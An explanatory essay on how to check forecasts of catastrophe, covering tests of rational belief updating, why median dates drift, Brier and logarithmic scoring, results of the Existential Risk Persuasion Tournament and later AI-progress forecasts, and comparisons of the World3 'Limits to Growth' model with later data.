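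These correlations can be misleading when the forecast is an average over many people. Suppose half the members of a panel hear some news in May and the other half in June, and each responds fully at once. The average moves in two predictable steps even though nobody under-reacted. Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, avoided this problem by using individual responses to two surveys of professional forecasters and one of consumers, and still found significant under-reaction in all three.

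Bakhshi and colleagues studied British inflation forecasts averaged across a survey of about 70 fund managers, with about 23 monthly forecasts for each of seven target dates. In the more reliable tests, they found no significant sign that revisions were predictable. The forecasts were too high on average, and consistently above the outcome for six of the seven dates. Bakhshi and colleagues warn against reading much into any one date, since a single late shock can leave every earlier forecast wrong in the same direction.

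### Movement and uncertainty

Another test, for probabilities, compares how much a forecaster changes her mind with how much she learns. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in her probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is her current probability. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

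The proof takes a few lines. If p is today's probability and q is tomorrow's, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Today she knows p but not q. If she is rational, the average of q over everything that might happen is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same holds for every later step, and so for the whole series.

The probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0%, and the movement (the sum of its squared changes) is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

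Suppose a forecaster gives a catastrophe a probability of 10%, then 30%, 10%, 30% and 10%. Each of the four changes is 0.2, or 0.04 when squared, so the movement is 4 × 0.04 = 0.16. Her uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end, so the reduction is zero.

A rational forecaster could have produced the same series, even though it looks bad. Her first rise from 10% to 30% can have a probability of up to 1/3, because the average of her possible next forecasts must equal her current 10%. The fall back to 10% can have a probability of up to 7/9, if the only alternative was a rise to 100%. Two such cycles have a probability of up to (1/3 × 7/9)², or 6.7%, which is unusual but above the 5% threshold that researchers normally use. The evidence against her is even weaker if a critic picked her out because her numbers jumped around, since some rational forecasters will have runs like this by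 chance.

A general test of total movement is much more lenient. In a draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show that a rational forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 1.64 by the time the outcome is known. At 0.04 per change, reaching that total would take 41 changes. The cutoff is cautious because it has to hold however the news arrives. No single series of forecasts can fail the test for moving too little, because news sometimes arrives in tiny steps.

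With many series, a checker can average the gap between movement and uncertainty reduction and test whether that average differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin suggest doing this only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take 19 series like the one above. Even then, the test often misses mild biases. When they simulated forecasters who gave each piece of news 85% of its proper weight, the test detected the bias 13% of the time with 10 series, 25% with 30, and 63% with 100, though few people have published 100 series of catastrophe forecasts.

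The draft applied the test to three large datasets. A ratio above 1 means too much movement for the uncertainty removed.

| Source of the probabilities | Events | Movement ÷ uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| An algorithm giving the chance of winning a baseball game | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Sports bets on the Betfair exchange | 286,257 | 1.05 |

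The volunteers moved their probabilities 20% too much. This tendency belonged to particular people, since those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. On Betfair, most of the excess movement came from very small trades, and the ratio fell to 1.01 without them.

Economists' forecasts under-react, while these volunteers revised their probabilities too much, but the two results are compatible. The groups were answering different kinds of question, and the volunteers were paid for taking part, not for accuracy. The tests also differ, since Nordhaus's checks whether one revision predicts the next, while Augenblick and Rabin's detects probabilities that drift back towards 50%.

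Random error in the reported numbers also looks like over-reaction. If each report has an independent error with variance σ², the expected excess movement is 2σ² per revision. Errors of about 5 percentage points would add 0.005 per revision, or 0.1 over 20 revisions. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has an expected total movement of about 0.09 before the outcome is known, so noise alone could double the figure. This makes low probabilities, which are common in catastrophe forecasting, especially hard to test. For the volunteers, Augenblick and Rabin calculated that noise could explain the result only if the errors had a standard deviation of 13 points when the true belief was 50%, which they considered implausible.

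*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on language models. Models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 answered questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and a second model read their reasoning and rated the probability it expressed at each step. The researchers then fitted a line to see whether the starting probability predicted the change. The slope should be zero for a rational forecaster, and a positive slope means that high probabilities tend to go higher and low ones lower. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in all 18 forecasting setups and significantly so in 15. The average was 0.037, so a starting probability 10 points higher went with an extra rise of about 0.4 points per step. Setups with slopes further from zero also tended to give less accurate forecasts. When two copies of a model debated each other, none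 of the forecasting slopes was significant.

Random error probably doesn't explain those positive slopes. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that random error pushes the slope below zero, so it would have hidden some of the effect. But the models in He and colleagues' experiment received no new evidence between reasoning steps, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to a correction.

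A forecaster can pass these tests and still be wrong. If she never hears about a piece of evidence, or about its retraction, her revisions can be rational given what she did hear, and so show no unusual pattern.

### Why median dates drift

Many catastrophe forecasts give a date instead of a probability. The same rule doesn't apply to median dates, so a forecaster whose median keeps moving later isn't necessarily repeating a mistake.

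Suppose an event has a constant 5% chance of happening each year, and the forecaster knows this. At the start of 2026 her median is 2039, because the cumulative chance passes 50% that year. If the event hasn't happened by the start of 2031, the cumulative chance from then on still takes 14 years to pass 50%, so her median moves to 2044.

| Start of year, with no event so far | Median year | Mean year | Chance by the end of 2039 | Chance in the next ten years |
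|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2039 | 2045 | 51% | 40% |
| 2031 | 2044 | 2050 | 37% | 40% |
| 2036 | 2049 | 2055 | 19% | 40% |

The forecaster has made no error, even though her median date moves one year later for each year that passes without the event. Her probability that the event will happen within the next ten years stays the same throughout.

The mean date also moves later each year the event doesn't happen, but it follows the usual rule once the cases where the event happens are included. Each year, there is a 95% chance that the mean moves one year later and a 5% chance that the event happens, which moves the date 19 years earlier, so the average change is zero. Anyone who looks only at forecasts of events that haven't happened yet sees only the moves to later dates. Even with both cases included, the median moves later by an average of 0.3 years each year, because it has a 95%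 chance of moving one year later and a 5% chance of moving 13 years earlier.

The quiet years are still some evidence that the risk is low, but the slipping median adds no further evidence because it is a consequence of those same years.

How far the median date should slip as years pass without the event depends on the original forecast. A forecaster who was certain that the event would happen between 2026 and 2045, and thought each year equally likely, would have started with a median at the end of 2035. After five quiet years, her median should be the middle of 2038, a slip of only half a year per year. A forecaster who isn't sure whether the yearly risk is 5% or 1% should gradually shift towards 1%, and her median should slip by more than a year per year.

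When a group that forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, such as the AI Futures Project, changes its median date, a reader can first calculate how much of the change comes from time passing without the event. She removes the dates that have passed from the group's earlier distribution and finds the median of what remains. Only the rest of the change needs another explanation, such as new data or a different model.

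A test for over- or under-reaction should use the group's probabilities for a fixed deadline, such as "by the end of 2039". It can't use mean dates unless the forecaster also reports how uncertain she is. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however much it swings, could be likely for a rational forecaster if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the test can detect when they have moved too much.

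## Scoring the forecasts that have resolved

Tests of how a forecaster revises her probabilities can expose bad habits, but only outcomes can show whether those probabilities are accurate. Most catastrophe forecasts won't resolve for decades, so checkers score the same people on shorter-term questions that already have. They then have to decide how much those scores matter for the long-term forecasts.

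### Scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared gap between a probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A checker averages this over many questions, and a lower average is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, including "no", which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. On that scale, even odds on everything would have scored 0.53 in one year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Anyone comparing scores from two studies should first check that both used the same scale.

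The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are again better. A 50% forecast scores 0.69 whatever happens. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0% and it happens, her logarithmic score is infinite, while her Brier score is only 1.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes b and reports r, her expected Brier score is

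b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

which is smallest when r = b. Some rules that look just as reasonable lack this property. If the score were the plain gap between p and o, someone who believed 10% would have an expected score of 0.1 + 0.8r, so she would do best by reporting zero. A tournament with that rule would pay people to call every unlikely catastrophe impossible.

A calibration curve shows which of a forecaster's probabilities are too high or too low. The checker groups the forecasts by stated probability and plots the share of events that happened in each group. For a well-calibrated forecaster with many resolved questions, the points lie close to the diagonal. But if 30% of the events in a set happen, a forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, even though her forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Her Brier score is 0.21. A second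 forecaster who gives half the events 60% and the other half 0% can also be perfectly calibrated, and he then scores a better 0.12. He has better resolution, which means he gives higher probabilities to the events that happen. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists calibration and resolution as the two key components of the Brier score.

None of these tools works well for rare events. Suppose two forecasters assess 100 unrelated catastrophes, each with a true probability of 1%. The first gives each catastrophe 1% and the second gives each 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 happens, and then the second forecaster looks slightly better on every measure. If one does happen, their Brier scores for it are 0.980 and 0.998, which hardly differ even though the first forecaster thought it ten times as likely. Their logarithmic scores, 4.6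 and 6.9, are much further apart. But that one event then outweighs about 250 questions on which nothing happened, so which forecaster scores better depends on whether a single catastrophe happens during the scoring period. Forecasts of human extinction have a further problem, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

### A gold medal in mathematics

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It asked domain experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record on short-range questions, about threats to humanity and about nearer developments. One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk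 forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Brier score if AI had fallen short | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Logarithmic score if AI had fallen short | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The likelihood ratio is 8.6 divided by 2.3, or about 3.7 in the experts' favour. This is the same information as the logarithmic scores give, since the two groups' scores differ by 1.32, the natural logarithm of 3.7. Someone who started at even odds on which group's probabilities to trust for this kind of question would end at 79% for the experts. If no AI system had reached gold level, the ratio would have been only 1.07 in favour of the superforecasters.

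The experts' forecast was better than the superforecasters' here, but it was still poor. A forecast of 50% would have had a Brier score of 0.25 and would have given the actual outcome almost six times the probability that the experts gave it.

Three other questions were about standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Models scored much higher than either group expected.

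| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives 65, which would move the onlooker from even odds to 98% in favor of the experts. But this counts some evidence more than once, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. If AI could never have reached Olympiad gold without also reaching the other three results, the probability of all four would equal the probability of gold alone, and the combined ratio would be 3.7. The right ratio is probably between 3.7 and 65, but calculating it would require each group's probability for all four outcomes together, which these forecasts don't include.

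### The tournament's results

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, roughly half of them superforecasters, who took part between June and October 2022. They first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate and forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes these stages and reports that the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions for 2024 and 2030.

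By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. On climate technology the forecasters had expected too much:

| In 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

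The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both climate technology questions because they expected faster progress. The AI experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did on the four AI questions, but there it made their forecasts more accurate.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile.

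Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change from the present value and one that extends the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The rules are therefore a sensible baseline for the price of hydrogen but a bad guide to catastrophes. Someone who always expects no change will give every catastrophe a 0% probability and get a perfect score each year until one happens.

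The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. For example, if five people give an event probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%, and it doesn't happen, their average Brier score is 0.035, mostly because of the 40% forecast, while the median forecast of 5% scores 0.0025. Two of the five people beat the median, but nobody could have known beforehand which two. A median can't remove an error that most of the group shares, such as the low expectations for AI.

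### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped to use the resolved questions to judge whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. They sorted the participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared each group's estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

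These scores can't settle the disagreement about long-run risk, because neither the more worried nor the less worried participants were better forecasters. The tournament therefore gives no grounds for dismissing high estimates of AI risk as poor judgement or low ones as naive.

The result doesn't show that the two sides are equally likely to be right about 2100. One side could be badly wrong without having made worse forecasts for 2024. Nor does it show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to long-run questions, because the test could easily have missed a modest relationship. With 38 questions, many of them related, luck accounts for part of each person's score, and luck weakens any correlation:

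observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If that share is a quarter and the true correlation between skill and estimated risk is 0.3, the expected correlation in the data is 0.15. With 169 people, that is about the smallest correlation that would be statistically significant, so the researchers would have missed the relationship about half the time. The participants were also a select group who varied far less in skill than the general public, which makes any effect of skill harder to detect.

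A strong correlation would have been ambiguous too. People who generally expect little to change tend to score well over a few quiet years, and they also tend to give low probabilities to catastrophe. They could rank as the most accurate forecasters without knowing anything special about the risks.

Short-run outcomes can help us choose between two views only if the views lead to different short-run forecasts. If two people both give an event in 2024 a 20% chance, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1 whether or not it happens, even if their forecasts for 2100 are far apart. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most concerned about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

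The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and Karger and colleagues found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of an embarrassing result fell. People on both sides may do this, so the explanation doesn't show which side is right.

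The experts' advantage on the AI questions is only indirect evidence about AI risk. The chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI is the chance that such AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives. Fast progress on mathematics problems is a reason to raise the estimated chance of arrival by any given date. It has much less bearing on the chance of catastrophe after arrival, and people who agree about the speed of progress can still disagree about that chance by a factor of a hundred.

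Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The tournament's forecasts for 2100 looked about 95 times as far ahead as those 300-day forecasts, and researchers have little evidence on how quickly skill fades over such periods. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions only one encouraging exception, a study of 25-year forecasts.

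The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The groups did disagree on one of them, which asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does, but only 1.09 in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't.

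### Later forecasts of AI progress

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022, so they might have done better with more recent information. The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025, and it gives some evidence on whether such information helps. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the general public. The panel runs for three years and repeats some questions, so researchers can also test how people revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on the first repeated question, which was about AI's impact on society by 2040.

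*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts, and Todd's own, with 18 months of AI progress. Benjamin Todd writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025. Two of his comparisons use FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Another uses time horizons published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, here 80%.

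| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
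| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of the panel expected even less than Todd did on the first two rows. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and experts did somewhat better, which matches the tournament's AI results. He also says most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

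Todd is marking his own work, though, and he chose which forecasts to include. He is open about his misses, counting three of his formal forecasts as within his stated ranges and two as much too slow. The timing of the review also creates a bias, because Todd published in October and many of these forecasts are for the end of 2026. A forecast that was too low can fail as soon as the real figure passes it, but one that was too high can't fail until the deadline. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies may turn out to be too high.

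Todd's most striking case hasn't fully resolved either. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, but he notes that formal validation could take several years.

Other selections of questions give different results. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that tracks the "loudest" public predictions, lists one success and four failures among those it has settled. The success was a prediction of Olympiad gold. All four failures were predictions of faster progress than occurred, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd, by contrast, thinks company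 leaders were only a little too optimistic. Neither sample is random, so neither can show how often such predictions come true. Similarly, when a critic called Metaculus's forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions "near chance", Metaculus replied that the claim relied on a small subset of its questions.

Some forecasters were also close, contrary to Todd's title. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median was 60%, which seemed fairly close to the outcome of 66.3%. Epoch AI later updated that outcome to 72.6%, which doubled the error, so a forecaster's score can change after a question has supposedly resolved.

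Forecasters disagree about what the misses imply. Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts see them as one big correlated failure, since AI abilities tend to rise together, and think progress may now return to a more normal pace. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from historical frequencies and adjusting a little, works badly for AI, and that people who extrapolate from scaling laws (the regular gains from more computing power and data) do better.

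Todd's account of his own errors supports the first group's point about correlation but gives no reason to expect a slowdown. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held, and several forecasts failed together. He also added percentage points when he should have thought in multiples, which would make a rise from 2% to 4% comparable to one from 10% to 20%. These are only two mistakes, however many questions they affected, but both concerned the pace of progress, so a forecaster who made them should revise her estimate of that pace.

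The panellists also disagree widely, which their average doesn't show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, although the median forecast was low. The institute plans to identify the panellists who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. Given the tournament's result, the most accurate panellists may not agree with one another about catastrophe.

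### Scoring questions that can't resolve in time

A prize for accuracy about 2100 won't motivate many people today, so the tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, and the organisers pay her according to how close she gets. They can pay her as soon as both groups have answered.

This encourages careful work if she expects the other group to be careful too. She can't see their answers, so her best way to predict them may be to study the question and estimate the true probability herself. The incentive weakens when she thinks they will get it wrong. Suppose she believes a risk is 10% but expects their median to be 1%, and the penalty is the squared gap between her answer and that median. If she is right about the median, answering 10% gives her a penalty of 0.0081 and answering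 1% gives her none, so she should answer 1% even if she has excellent evidence for 10%.

The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it measures agreement with a group, which may be wrong. On the Olympiad question, a superforecaster who answered 2.3% would have had a perfect reciprocal score against other superforecasters whose median was also 2.3%, but a Brier score of 0.955 once the question resolved. An expert who answered 8.6% would have had a worse reciprocal score against that group but a better Brier score.

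Organisers can reduce the problem by asking each person for both her own probability and her prediction of the other group's. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Those errors would lower their reciprocal scores, but they could still be right about the risk. Because each person's own probability remains unscored, the organisers still have no way to reward an accurate minority view.

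Readers can easily confuse the two numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report because of an error involving a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own view. A reader commenting on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* credits a blogger called titotal with a full explanation of the mistake.

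## Comparing a projected path with later data

A model that projects a collapse in 2030 often also projects population, food and industrial output for every year before then. As data come in, checkers can test the model long before the collapse is due by measuring how far the data differ from the projected values. They then either rescale the projection's timeline or refit the model.

Suppose a model projects that a quantity will grow at a steady rate from 100 to 200 over ten years, which implies 132 after four years. The measured value at that point is 120. The model projected 120 after 2.6 years, so the quantity is following the path at 0.66 times the projected pace. Rescaling the calendar to match puts the quantity at 200 after about 15 years instead of ten. Refitting the model lowers its growth rate from 7.2% to 4.7% a year, which also gives about 15 years. The two methods agree here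 because the model has only one parameter. In a model with feedbacks, refitting can change the shape of the path, while rescaling only stretches it.

If a forecaster published only an end date, the checker has to work out the path. For example, Anthropic, an AI company, predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without making intermediate predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the prediction more precisely, then works out what progress through 2027 would have to look like for it to be likely.

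### The World3 model

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is probably the best-known projection of global collapse. The Club of Rome, an international think tank, commissioned it from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their computer model, World3, covers population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. It uses system dynamics, which models how the parts of a system affect one another over time through feedbacks and delays.

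Two feedbacks drive growth in the model. A larger population has more children, who have children 15 to 30 years later, and more industrial capital allows more investment, which adds capital. Growth then runs into limits such as farmland and the stock of resources. As resources run down, industry has to put more of its capital into extracting what is left. That leaves less for farming, services and new investment, so output and food supply fall, and then population falls too.

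The team ran twelve scenarios. Later researchers have concentrated on four:

| Scenario | Assumptions | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (BAU) | Historical patterns continue | Collapse from resource depletion |
| BAU2 | Twice the resources of BAU | Collapse from pollution |
| Comprehensive technology (CT) | BAU2 plus exceptionally fast technological progress | Rising costs of technology cause declines, but no collapse |
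| Stabilized world (SW) | CT plus new social priorities, such as smaller families and a limit on industrial output | Population and welfare level off |

These are conditional forecasts, and the team stressed that they were not predictions. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) points out that the book claimed growth would stop before 2100 without major changes, and that the turning points in its graphs come after 2000. The lack of a collapse by 1990 was therefore no evidence against that claim, though critics have often said the book predicted that resources would run out by then.

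### Turner's and Herrington's comparisons

In 2008, Graham Turner compared three of the 1972 scenarios (BAU, CT and SW) with 30 years of data and found that BAU fitted best by a wide margin. He got the same result in 2012 with 40 years of data. A Resilience article places that scenario's turning points in the mid-2020s for industrial output and the mid-2030s for population.

Turner's comparisons were a real test, because nobody could have tuned the 1972 model to data from later decades. But he left out BAU2, so he couldn't tell whether the world was heading for a resource crisis or a pollution crisis.

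Gaya Herrington included it and used World3-03, the 2004 version of the model, which adds human welfare and the ecological footprint (the area of productive land and sea needed to support people's consumption). Some of the model's variables have no direct counterpart in official statistics, so she used proxies. Her proxies for pollution were the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and plastic production, and those for resources were estimates of the remaining fossil fuels and of 21 metals.

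Both researchers measured the fit with the normalised root mean square difference:

error = √[average of (model − data)²] / average of the data

Suppose the data are 100, 110 and 120, and the model gives 105, 115 and 130. The squared gaps are 25, 25 and 100, which average 50. The square root of 50 is about 7.1, and dividing that by the average of the data, 110, gives an error of 6.4%.

Herrington also compared the latest levels and rates of change, allowing errors of up to 20% in levels and 50% in rates. She then counted how many of ten variables each scenario fitted best, counting ties for every tied scenario. CT fitted 7 best, BAU2 6, BAU 4 and SW 3. This reversed Turner's ranking, although most of the levels were within 20% of the data in all four scenarios.

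The ranking therefore depended mainly on rates of change, which are sensitive to a single new data point. CT ranked first on human welfare because its rate was off by 40%, within the 50% limit, while the rates for BAU2 and SW were off by 62% and 67%. Herrington warned that the next year's figures could bring both within the limit.

Her comparison also gave BAU and BAU2 identical scores on natural resources, the one variable where their assumptions differ. She explains that she set the stock to 1 in 1900 in both scenarios, but this alone shouldn't make the curves coincide, because the same consumption uses up a smaller fraction of BAU2's stock, which is twice as large.

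### The recalibration

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) refitted the World3-03 model in *Recalibration of limits to growth*. Their program adjusted 35 parameters to match eight data series, mostly covering the last 50 years. It started with the BAU2 settings and tried 60 values for each parameter, from 50% to 150% of the starting value. It kept the best set and repeated the search around it until the error stopped falling.

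They weighted the series by how accurate they considered the data. The last three columns of the table show the error for each scenario.

| Variable | Data | Weight | BAU | BAU2 | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Number of people | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Industrial output | Index of industrial production | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | Calories per day | 0.7 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
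| Pollution | Carbon dioxide concentration | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Non-renewable resources | Fossil fuel consumption | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Services per person | Education index | 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 0.62 |
| Human welfare | Human Development Index | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Ecological footprint | Published footprint estimates | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

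The large errors look worse than they are. The model and the data use different units for five of the variables, including industrial output and services, so Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates instead of levels. If the food supply grows by an average of 0.5% a year and the model's growth rate is typically off by half a percentage point, the error is 1, even though the level may be nearly right.

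The recalibration reduced the total error by 18% compared with BAU, but the fit got worse for food, resources and human welfare, where the error doubled. Population has the highest weight but accounts for under 1% of the total error because its errors are small. Food accounts for about a third of the total.

BAU fits slightly better than BAU2 in this table, which agrees with Turner but not with Herrington. That ranking depends on the industrial output series. If it is removed and the other series keep the same weights, BAU2 fits better, with an average error of about 0.31 compared with 0.33 for BAU.

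Some of the parameters changed enormously:

| Parameter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of industrial capital | 2 years | 15.2 years |
| Delay before pollution takes effect | 20 years | 116 years |
| Time to develop land for cities and industry | 10 years | 0.5 years |
| Share of people in the labour force | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| Initial stock of resources | 1.0 trillion units | 1.3 trillion units |

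A labour force share above 1 is impossible, which suggests that the program was using this parameter to compensate for an error elsewhere. With 35 adjustable parameters and only eight smooth series, many combinations can fit about equally well.

Nebel and colleagues found that the estimate of resources depended on where the search started. When it started with BAU's stock of resources, it ended slightly below that figure, but when it started with twice as much, it ended between the BAU and BAU2 figures. The total errors were nearly the same. The researchers acknowledge that the program may have found a local minimum, a set of parameters that fits better than similar sets but isn't the best overall.

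In the recalibrated run, food and population peak a few years later than in BAU and at higher levels. Industrial output also peaks higher, but earlier, at about the present. Pollution peaks about 50 years later, but the article is inconsistent about the height of that peak, describing it as lower in two passages and higher in another. Resource depletion still causes the collapse, which begins between 2024 and 2030.

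These dates are less certain than the improved fit might suggest. Nebel and colleagues caution that the timing of the peak is unreliable because resources and pollution are the hardest sectors to compare with data. They also fitted the model to the whole record, which left no data for testing it. A stricter check would fit the parameters to data up to 2000 and compare the model's projections for the next 20 years with the later data. It would also test a simple extension of each trend over the same period, since a complicated model should be more accurate than that.

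### Nordhaus and other critics

Economists criticised the approach from the start. Nebel and colleagues recount that in 1973 William Nordhaus criticised system dynamics for making "measurements without data". A modeller can write down how pollution affects farming, for example, without estimating the effect from observations. The later comparisons partly address this criticism, because the model's outputs have stayed fairly close to the data. But matching eight outputs isn't the same as measuring the relationships inside the model, and the impossible labour force share suggests that the data don't determine those relationships.

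Other critics showed that small changes to the parameters could alter the results. Turner and Herrington replied that the general behaviour matters more than any one parameter. All of Nebel and colleagues' test runs ended in overshoot and collapse, which is evidence that the pattern survives changes to the parameters they varied. Every run used the same equations, so the runs aren't evidence that those equations are right.

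Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen objected that World3 has no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Herrington replies that Solow expected scarcity to create public demand for higher taxes on scarce resources, and this hasn't happened. No country's taxes fully cover the social costs of pollution and depletion, and governments subsidise fossil fuels by 6.5% of world output. This answers Solow's expectation about taxes well, but higher market prices could still encourage substitution without a tax.

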